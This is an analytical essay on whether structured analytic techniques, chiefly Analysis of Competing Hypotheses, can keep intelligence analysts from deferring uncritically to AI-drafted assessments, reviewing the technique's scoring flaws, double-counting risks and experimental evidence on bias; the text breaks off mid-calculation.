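# Can structured analytic techniques protect intelligence analysts from deferring to AI assessments?

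## What structured techniques are and how AI assessments reach analysts

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures for reaching a judgement on an intelligence question. Analysts write down their reasoning so that colleagues can inspect it, and the techniques are designed to reduce the biases of unaided thinking. Agencies in the United States, Britain and other NATO countries teach them. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst uses a matrix to rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

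Designers created structured analytic techniques to address human error. Analysts now also work with AI systems that can draft conclusions, and it is unclear whether techniques meant to help analysts check their own hunches also help them question the AI's conclusions. Researchers have published no trial that tests whether a named technique reduces deference to AI among working analysts, so any answer has to rely on related evidence.

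### What an all-source analyst does

An all-source analyst answers questions for policymakers and commanders by combining every kind of report available, including accounts from human agents, intercepted communications, satellite images, diplomatic cables and the open press. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* describes CIA officers working through snippets from spies and covert devices to build assessments of other countries' plans and capabilities. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as delegation, in which a policymaker who cannot sit in on another government's deliberations hands both the sensing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. On that view, an analyst who adopts an AI system's conclusion delegates the sense-making a second time, possibly without the policymaker's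 knowledge.

Analysts often don't know for years whether a judgement was true, partly because of the kind of question they are asked. Ariel Sheen's *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduce a distinction from the standard handbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson between secrets, which somebody knows and a spy could discover, and mysteries, such as what a leader will do next. The number of missiles in a depot is a secret, but whether a president will fire them in the spring is a mystery, because the president may not have decided yet. Opponents also hide and fake evidence, and a warning that leads a government to act may prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

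Even a known outcome is limited evidence of whether a judgement was sound, because analysts usually state probabilities. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. If an analyst calls an attack likely and none comes, the judgement may still have been sound. Only a long run of judgements would show whether it was typical of good work. A weather forecaster can build up that record within a season, but an analyst on a slow-moving account may not do so in a career. That analyst has just as little chance to learn from experience how often an AI system is right on the same questions. Justin Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that fast digital platforms pose a related danger, because they can wear down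 deep understanding and the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

### Biases, deference and over-reliance

Two of the three biases that matter most here are confirmation bias and anchoring. Confirmation bias is seeking, or giving more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an analyst who expects an attack from the north might count every convoy on the northern road as proof and explain away bridging equipment in the south. Anchoring is staying too close to the first judgement or figure one saw. If an early report puts the enemy force at 40,000 and much better imagery later points to 90,000, an anchored analyst might settle on 55,000.

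Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, image-recognition software might label a column of fuel tankers as missile launchers, and an analyst who would have recognised the tankers might pass the label on without opening the picture. Speakers at an April 2026 conference in Washington raised this worry about confident AI output that an adversary may have poisoned, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account by the host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP).

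An analyst defers when she adopts an AI assessment without weighing it independently, whether or not it is right. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. People often confuse deference with these errors, but deferring to a better judge can be the correct policy, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice.

A procedure can reduce an analyst's over-reliance on AI and still make her less accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the analyst, working alone, answers 65 correctly. If she always defers to the system, she scores 80, with 20 cases of over-reliance. Suppose a procedure then makes her more suspicious, and she overrules the system on 30 questions, 10 where it was wrong and 20 where it was right. Her over-reliance falls to 10 cases, which would look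 like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance, but her score also falls, to 70. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the system raises her score only when more than half of the overruled answers were wrong.

Analysts have duties beyond accuracy. ODNI's standards require them to explain the basis for the uncertainty in their major judgements and to separate information from assumption. An analyst who has merely adopted a conclusion will struggle to do either, even when the conclusion is true.

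### How the techniques arose

ACH came out of the CIA. Richards Heuer, an officer there, wrote articles for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986 that turned experiments from cognitive psychology into practical advice. The CIA later collected them as a book. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes how analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. But most of that evidence may fit other answers equally well.

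In the book's introduction, CIA veteran Jack Davis explains why urging analysts to do better had not been enough. From 1982 to 1986 Robert Gates, then head of analysis, personally reviewed almost every in-depth assessment before publication and sent many back for weak support. Standards rose quickly, but nobody had spelled out how analysts were to meet them, and Davis thought the lasting benefit was smaller as a result. A written procedure is meant to fill that gap.

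Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British agencies judged that the country held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, writes in an article for Centrum Balticum that this failure led politicians in both countries to press for formal analytical standards. In 2004 the US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which also responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director's office (ODNI) responsible for standards of analytic tradecraft, meaning analysts' working methods. The office set those standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015, according to ODNI's *Objectivity*.

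Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out the standards. Analysts must use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and stay alert to the influence of existing judgements. The agencies must train analysts in the standards every year and grade finished products against them. The directive does not mention AI, and it does not name ACH or any other technique, so an analyst can comply without using ACH.

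The techniques appear in training manuals. The public edition of CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* dates from March 2009, and a reader's summary, mattdot's *A Tradecraft Primer*, counts twelve techniques in it. The CIA's training school must have had an earlier version, because the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a companion to it. The agency built its introductory courses for analysts on the techniques in its manual.

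RAND, the research institute, reported in 2016 that the agencies were strongly promoting the techniques but had made little effort to find out whether they improve analysis. Gustafson suggests that too little structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021, and that rigorous structure may explain why American and British analysts foresaw the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both are conjectures, and the Americans and British may have had better sources than the French and Germans. His main defence is that the techniques are meant to make reasoning transparent and open to review, so critics who complain that they do not reliably raise accuracy mistake their purpose. But a technique could achieve this without stopping an analyst from accepting a wrong AI assessment.

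### Five techniques

Heuer set out ACH in eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of analysts with different outlooks.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each, including one's own assumptions and anything one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along the rows, marking each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
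4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where needed, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks first for the time being.
6. Check how far the conclusion hangs on a few items, and what would follow if these were wrong, misread or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the favourite.
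8. Name future events that would show that matters are taking another course.

Heuer thought the third step was the most important and the easiest to get wrong. It depends on diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. Heuer's worked example considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation has no diagnostic value, since he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad have some, because they are more probable if Iraq is preparing to strike. Heuer also warned that the ranking in step five is rough, because a count of minuses can't show how serious each one is, and that analysts must make the final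 judgment themselves.

The other four techniques are simpler. In a key assumptions check, a team writes down its current judgement and lists everything that has to be true for it to hold, such as "tanks can only use the northern road". For each assumption, the team then asks why anyone believes it and what would make it false.

In devil's advocacy, one person or a small group is assigned to build the best possible case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe that case. The aim is to expose weak evidence that analysts overlooked because they agreed.

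The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. The members imagine that their plan, or in intelligence work their judgement, has turned out badly wrong, and each writes down reasons why before the group compares lists.

In red teaming, a group plays the role of an adversary and works out what that adversary would see, want and do, given its culture and constraints. Many people also use the term more loosely for any independent team that challenges a plan or conclusion.

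An analyst can begin ACH before she favours any answer, whereas devil's advocacy, a premortem and a key assumptions check all require an existing judgement. This difference in timing may matter a good deal when the analyst is working with an AI assessment.

### What AI does for analysts in late 2026

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told American intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, reports Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is setting up an AI mission centre. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke on 30 June of "widespread adoption" and of taking "smart risks". Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, added that "only people can decide which path to follow".

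Much of the AI use that officials describe is sorting and summarising. The NSA wants AI to help analysts sift very large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency's deputy director said the goal is to enhance analysts, not replace them (quoted in GovCIO Media, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*). At the American military command for the Indo-Pacific, SCSP reports, technical staff work directly with commanders to deploy tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months.

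The CIA is going further by adding AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms, as its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that they will flag trends, edit for clarity, check drafts against tradecraft standards and "help draft key judgments". Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but it is hard to draft key judgements without doing some of that thinking. They are the headline conclusions of an assessment and may be all that a busy reader reads. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico's reporting, also lists verifying findings among the software's tasks.

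Ellis also disclosed that the CIA, which had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It is uncertain how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says nobody was involved, and The Decoder calls the report fully autonomous, but SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". SCSP's wording deserves at least as much trust as the headlines. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the report gave a judgement or only compiled facts.

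That distinction determines what an analyst can check. If an AI system summarises forty cables, she can open the cables and check the summary against them. If it predicts that the attack will probably come from the north, no document contains the answer, so she has to weigh the evidence herself or accept the system's judgement. The AI assessments that matter for deference are judgements of this second kind.

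In practice, this distinction is blurred. Software that ranks incoming reports determines which evidence the analyst sees first, and a summary can omit the one source that disagreed. Image analysis falls somewhere in between. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the models the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses on satellite and drone images identify objects and also help analysts infer what is happening at a site over time.

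The order of work may also be changing. Around 2020 a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected AI mainly to triage, search and summarise. For work that required judgement, CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* had the analyst form an initial view and then test it against contrary reports and rival hypotheses that the software found, partly to counter confirmation bias and anchoring. An AI coworker that drafts key judgements could reverse this order, leaving the analyst to test the AI's draft. In these public accounts, CIA officials have not said whether analysts will record their own judgement before they see the draft.

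## Why a technique built for human bias might or might not work on AI advice

Suppose an AI coworker has drafted an assessment that the attack will probably come from the north. An analyst who defers passes the conclusion on without asking what else might explain the reports, looking for evidence against it, or writing down her own reasons. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) would make her do all three, which is the main argument that it could help with AI advice. The main argument against is that Heuer designed ACH to make analysts less attached to their own favourite answers, and this answer came from the AI.

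### What the technique would add

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes ACH as a way to make analysts consider alternative hypotheses and the evidence against each of them. An analyst can do this whether the leading hypothesis came from her, a colleague or a machine.

Some of Heuer's detailed instructions suit an AI draft surprisingly well. He tells analysts to ask what they should be seeing if a hypothesis were true, and why they are not seeing it. For example, if an attack were coming from the north, field hospitals should be moving there, but a draft compiled from incoming reports may not mention that no one has reported such movement. He also tells analysts not to rule out deception until they have disproved it, because a competent deceiver leaves little trace. This matters if an adversary planted some of the reports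 the AI system read. Finally, he suggests going back to the original sources instead of relying on someone else's interpretation, which is also good advice for analysts using an AI summary.

Heuer thought that most people can't keep several hypotheses in mind and compare each of them with every item of evidence, so they settle for the first answer that seems good enough. He saw it as an advantage that ACH makes analysts spend more time on the hypotheses they think unlikely. It is tempting to skip that work when an AI has already produced a finished draft.

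In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from an AI fact-checker. Participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but this only slightly reduced the quality of the information they gathered themselves. A procedure that merely restored their effort would therefore probably have helped them little. Intelligence questions take far longer to research than these statements did, so skipping the work may do more harm.

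### An assessment that arrives from outside

Heuer's technique counters an analyst's attachment to the hypothesis she favours by making her look for evidence against it. But an analyst who has just read an AI draft may not have a favourite, and she may not be attached to the AI's conclusion either. She may accept it because the system was right last month, because the prose is fluent and confident, or because she has only ten minutes.

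This objection loses some of its force with time. Once an analyst has adopted the AI draft's conclusion as her own belief, she is likely to read later reports in light of it, as Heuer described, and ACH could then help her. But the draft may already have shaped what she puts into the matrix, since she will tend to think of the alternatives mentioned in the draft and use the reports cited there as evidence. Heuer wanted a group with different outlooks to propose the hypotheses because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. If everyone in the group has read the same draft, their outlooks may differ less.

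The AI system also supplies reasons. In 1999 a completed matrix was fair evidence that somebody had thought about each cell, because there was no other way to fill it in. Now an analyst can copy the reasons in the AI's draft into the cells, or ask the system to fill in the whole matrix.

One of Heuer's safeguards could make this worse. If the matrix disagrees with the analyst's own view, he tells her that she must have left something out and should add it so that the analysis reflects her best judgement. This is sensible advice for an expert who knows more than she has written down, but an analyst who took her judgement from an AI system could follow it and adjust the matrix until it agreed with the AI.

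### How ACH scores the evidence

Even if an analyst fills in the matrix honestly, the way ACH adds up the ratings may make it a poor check on the AI's conclusion. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with two hypotheses and five items of evidence. The analyst rates each item from 2 (highly consistent with the hypothesis) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to −2 (highly inconsistent).

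| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

Four pieces of evidence strongly support A and one counts strongly against it. Almost nothing supports B, and one piece counts mildly against it. B still ranks higher because the analyst adds up only the negative ratings.

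Putting probabilities on the evidence shows what she loses. An item's likelihood ratio is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose each of the first four items is twice as probable under A as under B, and the fifth is a quarter as probable. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply: 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ¼ = 4. If A and B started out equally likely, A now has an 80 per cent chance of being true. An analyst who trusted the ACH ranking would choose B and be wrong four times in five. If an AI system had proposed A, the technique would have led her to reject a good assessment.

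The rule also favours vague hypotheses. Hardly any report is inconsistent with "the enemy has not yet decided", so that hypothesis gets few minuses even if little evidence supports it. A hedged AI conclusion could survive ACH for the same reason.

Heuer gave little weight to the pluses because most evidence for a favourite hypothesis fits the others as well. When an item fits all the hypotheses equally, its likelihood ratio is 1 and ignoring it does not affect the comparison. In the example, however, the items fit A much better than B, so by ignoring them the analyst discards the diagnostic evidence that Heuer wanted her to find. He also offered an optional refinement, in which she writes in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. She could then calculate likelihood ratios from those numbers instead of counting minuses.

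### Further criticisms and the defenders' reply

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule comes from a misreading of Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, who argued that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan disproves "all swans are white". But intelligence hypotheses are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary report rarely settles them because it may be mistaken or an adversary may have planted it.

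A more basic complaint is that nobody has defined "consistent". Mandel and colleagues point out that an analyst might take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just how typical the evidence seems of the hypothesis. These can differ widely. Suppose an army always moves bridging equipment before a river crossing, but also moves it every month for maintenance. The equipment is nearly certain to move if a crossing is coming, but its movement is weak evidence of one. Two analysts could give that evidence opposite ratings while both following the instructions. The British defence ministry's handbook is clearer than the American primer here because it tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

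ACH also has no step for considering how common something is in general, known as its base rate. Dhami and colleagues note that its results will depart from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others. For example, if 19 out of 20 troop build-ups on a border are exercises and one precedes an attack, a report of forward fuel dumps that is four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise raises the chance of an attack from 5 to about 17 per cent. But if the analyst marks the report as inconsistent with an exercise and has no other evidence, ACH ranks the attack first. She could add a row for the fact that exercises are more common, but it would count for at most two minuses against an attack, whether the odds were 2 to 1 or 200 to 1. ACH could therefore fail to correct an AI assessment that ignored the base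 rate.

The philosopher Nicholaos Jones thinks ACH does about as well as rival methods of testing hypotheses in some respects, but he finds it unstable because its results can depend on how analysts divide evidence into items. If an analyst enters "fuel deliveries in the north have stopped" as one row, it might count once against a northern attack. If she gives each of the three cables that reported it a separate row, it counts three times. The ranking of the hypotheses may then change, even though she has learned nothing new. Jones sees no rule for dividing evidence that would remove this arbitrariness.

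Welton Chang and colleagues object that structured techniques treat biases as if people erred in only one direction. An analyst can be underconfident as well as overconfident, and a warning against overconfidence makes underconfidence worse. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. The same objection applies to AI advice, because if an analyst already gives an AI system too little credit, a technique that teaches her to doubt it will increase her error.

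Defenders have mostly replied that the techniques are worth having even if they are imperfect. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) consider it premature to believe, as intelligence agencies usually do, that the techniques almost certainly do no harm and probably do some good. The scoring example supports their view, since it shows how ACH could lead an analyst away from the better-supported answer. Heuer's own defence is better because he called the count of minuses a rough ranking and left the decision to the analyst. But if the analyst has to correct the ranking with her own judgement, it gives her little independent protection when that judgement came from an AI draft.

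Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that a written record not only makes reasoning visible but also lets an agency review past assessments, which gives analysts the feedback they need to improve. He also argues that discipline reduces the risk of a catastrophic misjudgement even if the gains in accuracy are modest, though he gives no measurements to support this. He is wary of AI partly because he thinks it cannot clearly lay out its reasoning. Current systems will give reasons for almost anything on request, and this creates a different problem for his argument, because a record helps reviewers only if it shows how the analyst reached her judgement. If she accepted the AI's conclusion first and completed the matrix afterwards, reviewers will see a weighing of alternatives that never took place.

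### Counting the same reports twice

Giving an AI assessment its own row in the matrix is a serious mistake if the system has read the same reports as the analyst. She might reasonably conclude that it deserves one, since Heuer has analysts enter their own assumptions and deductions.

Take two hypotheses, an attack from the north and an attack from the south, and suppose they start out equally likely. The reports, taken together, are four times as probable if the attack is coming from the north. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the northern attack has a probability of 80 per cent. The AI system reads these reports and also concludes that the attack will come from the north. If the analyst treats this conclusion as new evidence of equal weight, she multiplies by 4 again:

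1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

She has learned nothing that justifies the increase. Given those reports, the system would have reached the same conclusion wherever the attack was coming from. Its conclusion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should still be 80 per cent. Yet her estimated chance of being wrong has fallen from one in five to one in seventeen. Intelligence officers call a similar error circular reporting, in which one source reaches them by two routes and looks like two sources.

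In an ordinary ACH matrix, the error adds a minus to every hypothesis except the northern attack, because the row "AI assessment: north" is inconsistent with all the others. The draft's supporting reasons can make this worse. If it offers five bullet points that all derive from one intercepted phone call, an analyst who enters each of them counts the call five times. The analyst has then divided the evidence according to the layout of the AI draft, and how to divide evidence was the question that worried Jones.

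Sometimes the AI's conclusion is new evidence. The system may draw on reports the analyst has not seen, or detect a pattern she missed. The likelihood ratio is then above 1, by an amount that depends on how much the system adds to what she already knows. She can't estimate that amount unless she knows which sources the system used. If she enters the underlying reports but not the conclusion, she avoids counting the same evidence twice, but she may give too little weight to a pattern that only the system found.

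### When challenge raises accuracy

Suppose the analyst makes none of these mistakes, and a procedure makes her more critical of AI assessments. Whether she becomes more accurate depends on which assessments she rejects. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. As an illustration, suppose she rejects 20 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones before the procedure, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones afterwards. Many researchers would be pleased with this result, since she catches twice as many errors and her rejection rate for right answers rises by only 5 percentage points.

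If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, it gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong. The procedure leads the analyst to catch 6 more of those wrong answers and reject 3.5 more of the 70 right ones, so her accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, she catches only 2 more wrong answers and rejects 4.5 more right ones, so her accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The gains and losses are equal when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time.

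| AI's accuracy | If she always accepts | Before the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 87.5% | 85% |

If the procedure increases the share of wrong answers she rejects by *w* and the share of right answers she rejects by *r*, it raises accuracy when the AI's own accuracy is below *w* / (*w* + *r*). Here *w* is 20 points and *r* is 5, so the threshold is 20/25, or 80 per cent. A procedure that only made her more suspicious of every answer would raise both shares by the same amount, and would help only if the AI were wrong more often than right. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, *w* has to be more than 19 times as large as *r*. So as AI systems improve, a technique has to become much more selective to be worth using.

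Two features of intelligence work move the break-even point in opposite directions. First, many questions have more than two possible answers, so an analyst who rightly rejects "north" may still choose wrongly between "south" and "no attack". If she finds the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the break-even point in the example falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Second, some errors do more damage than others. On a yes-or-no question, if accepting a wrong assessment does three times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the procedure reduces total damage as long as the AI is right less than about 92 per cent of the time. An agency might therefore reasonably want its analysts to challenge an AI assessment of "no attack" even when doing so makes them less accurate on average.

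The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how a less selective challenge can go wrong. Their AI fact-checker gave calibrated probabilities, so statements it rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true about 90 per cent of the time. When it was confident, participants who saw its prediction did worse than the AI alone. They gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. A technique that encouraged more doubt about the AI would presumably have made their judgements worse. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones.

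That result came from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement still gave people some cases, but it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The participants were untrained, the statements they checked had known answers, and no adversary was trying to fool them, so the result doesn't show that trained analysts would add as little. Checking whether an AI system is calibrated is also much harder on intelligence questions, where the answers may take years to arrive. Unless an agency knows that the system is calibrated on such questions, it can't safely use the system's confidence to decide which assessments its analysts should challenge.

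What the analyst knows matters as much as how critical she is. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a case in which people know only part of what the AI knows. In that case, the AI would perform better deciding alone than in even the best collaboration. An analyst who has read only the reports in the system's files may be close to that position, unless she reasons about them better than the AI does. She can contribute more if she has spoken to the officer who runs the source, can read files the system cannot search, or remembers that the same general staged a false build-up three years ago. A technique that prompted her to write down such knowledge before judging the AI's answer would give her better grounds for rejecting it than suspicion alone.

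## Experiments on whether ACH reduces anchoring and confirmation bias

Heuer's case for ACH rests on the assumptions that analysts stick too closely to their first answer and that filling in a matrix makes them less attached to it. Researchers have tested both assumptions since the 1980s, mostly on small groups, and still disagree about whether analysts have this tendency.

### Whether analysts show the biases

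In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989), Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked them where the enemy would attack. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. The analysts worked in pairs. Each pair chose the most likely of three routes, stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. The pairs gave a new estimate after each batch and finally rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted the route they had chosen.

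Confidence started high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had picked, even though nine reports pointed each way. If the reports were about equally strong, nobody had reason to become more confident. The analysts usually recognised a contrary report as contrary, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one, often treated it as neutral, and sometimes attributed it to enemy deception.

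An analyst can have good reason to discount a report that conflicts with her view. Heuer tells analysts to keep deception in mind, and a report that conflicts with a well-supported view is more likely than most to be mistaken. But if she then becomes more confident in her view because so little contradicts it, she is using the view as evidence for itself.

In 2024 Dhami, Belton and colleagues challenged the idea that analysts are prone to confirmation bias in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. They gave 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets four problems, each with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence in an ACH-style matrix with the ratings already filled in. The researchers had arranged the ratings so that each person's answers would show how they used the evidence. Forty-one people (66 per cent) weighed the evidence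 on both sides, 12 counted only the supporting evidence, and 9 counted only the contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes.

Two of the problems differed in how credible the evidence was, and 83 per cent of the participants changed their answer when they should have. Almost everyone who weighed both supporting and contrary evidence did so, compared with a third of those who counted only contrary evidence, though that third was just three people.

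These results conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch participants had no earlier judgement to defend, and the researchers had already decided what each item meant. Tolcott's analysts, by contrast, had committed to a route and had to interpret the reports themselves. An analyst could add up existing ratings fairly but still favour her own view when rating the evidence herself. Dhami and colleagues list biased interpretation of new evidence among the topics for future studies.

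Other evidence that analysts reason well is suggestive at best. In an earlier survey by Dhami and Careless, 113 analysts reported using careful methods more often than intuitive ones at three of six stages of their work, and about equally often at the other three. Such self-reports are weak evidence because people may not notice their own biases. A trial with 50 British analysts provides stronger evidence, although it mainly tested accuracy. Few of those analysts counted only the supporting evidence.

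Martha Whitesmith compared experiments that used intelligence scenarios with experiments that did not. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, she argues that there is no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence work differently from other work. Unless better evidence appears, it seems sensible to assume that analysts are about as biased as other people doing similar tasks.

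### The battleship experiment

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran the first known trial of ACH with analysts at the American military's regional intelligence centres. His paper came out in January 2000. The analysts worked on two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reports that the structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and made little difference on the other. Folker took a more favourable view, concluding that analysts would benefit from more structure, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). But he measured whether analysts reached the correct answer, so even the improvement on one problem doesn't show that ACH reduced a bias.

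Cheikes and colleagues, at the research corporation MITRE, measured bias directly. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants considered why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa exploded in April 1989. Nobody has ever established the cause, and the researchers offered three explanations:

- **Ramming:** an unqualified crewman pushed the powder bags in too fast or too far.
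- **Static:** friction produced a spark.
- **Sabotage:** the gun captain hid an incendiary device among the bags.

The participants received 60 items of evidence by email, in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely they thought each one was. The researchers randomly assigned 12 of them to use ACH. They took a short tutorial and, as they read, filled in a matrix rating every item against every explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The other 12 read the evidence and gave their points without the matrix, then filled it in at the end so that the researchers could compare the ratings.

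To test for anchoring, the researchers controlled the order of the evidence. Evidence in the first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, and none of it counted against any explanation. Most of the contrary evidence in the last two rounds counted against ramming and sabotage. By the researchers' ratings, static finished with 11 points of support and 2 against. Ramming had 12 points of support and sabotage 12.5, each with 4.75 against. Someone who had not anchored on the early evidence should therefore have moved towards static.

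The ACH users' average for static rose from 22.9 points after the first round to 31.6 after the last, while the other group's fell from 30.2 to 28.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups still ranked ramming first. The researchers also found no sign that ACH users gave up the explanation they had favoured after the first round more readily than the other group did.

Cheikes and colleagues called their evidence on anchoring weak. Many participants disagreed with them about how strong the evidence in the task was, and those participants could have had good reason to stay with the ramming hypothesis.

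The researchers measured confirmation bias separately. Everyone read the same items, so without confirmation bias, a person's belief after one round should not predict how she rates the evidence in the next. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. Three explanations and three pairs of successive rounds gave nine correlations, which combined to 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it. Both groups were biased, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

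As Tolcott and colleagues had also found, the bias affected how much weight participants gave the evidence. They agreed on whether an item supported or contradicted an explanation, but gave it more weight when it supported the one they favoured. They mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings.

ACH affected how people read neutral items. When people without ACH saw meaning in an item that had none, they took it as support 61 times out of 78. ACH users did so about half the time (53 out of 101). The people without ACH leaned towards support whether or not they favoured the explanation, so this was a general tendency to say "yes" rather than confirmation bias.

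The best-known finding came from dividing the participants by experience. The table gives the combined correlation between belief and later ratings.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

Among people without experience, ACH users showed far less confirmation bias. Among former or current analysts, ACH made no significant difference, and the correlation was slightly higher among those who used ACH. The researchers found no evidence that ACH reliably reduces confirmation bias in the people it was designed for.

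This pattern would make sense if experience had already taught analysts what ACH teaches beginners. But the evidence for the reduction in bias comes from comparing seven people with five. The researchers had not recruited analysts for the purpose and described their presence as "fortuitous". Their significance test also treated nine correlations from each of the five people as 45 separate observations, which makes the result look much firmer than it is.

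A correlation of this kind isn't always bias, either. A participant who knew something about gunpowder might have had good reason to find static implausible. She would then have given it few points early on and given low ratings to the later evidence for it, and the researchers would have counted this as confirmation bias.

The groups also rated the evidence at different times, the ACH users as they read it and the others later. The researchers found no sign that the delay had changed the other group's ratings, but they could check this only among the 12 experienced participants. A 2008 paper with Paul Lehner as first author reports the same experiment.

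### Why a null result from 24 people says little

A test can miss a real effect when the sample is small and people vary a lot. In the MITRE experiment, ACH users moved 8.7 points towards static and the others moved 1.7 points away, a gap of 10.4 points. That would be a useful benefit if it were real. But one participant moved 42 points away from static and another moved 40 points towards it. The standard deviation of these changes, a measure of their spread, was 17.2 points. With 12 people in each group, the uncertainty in the gap (its standard error) is about

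17.2 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 7 points.

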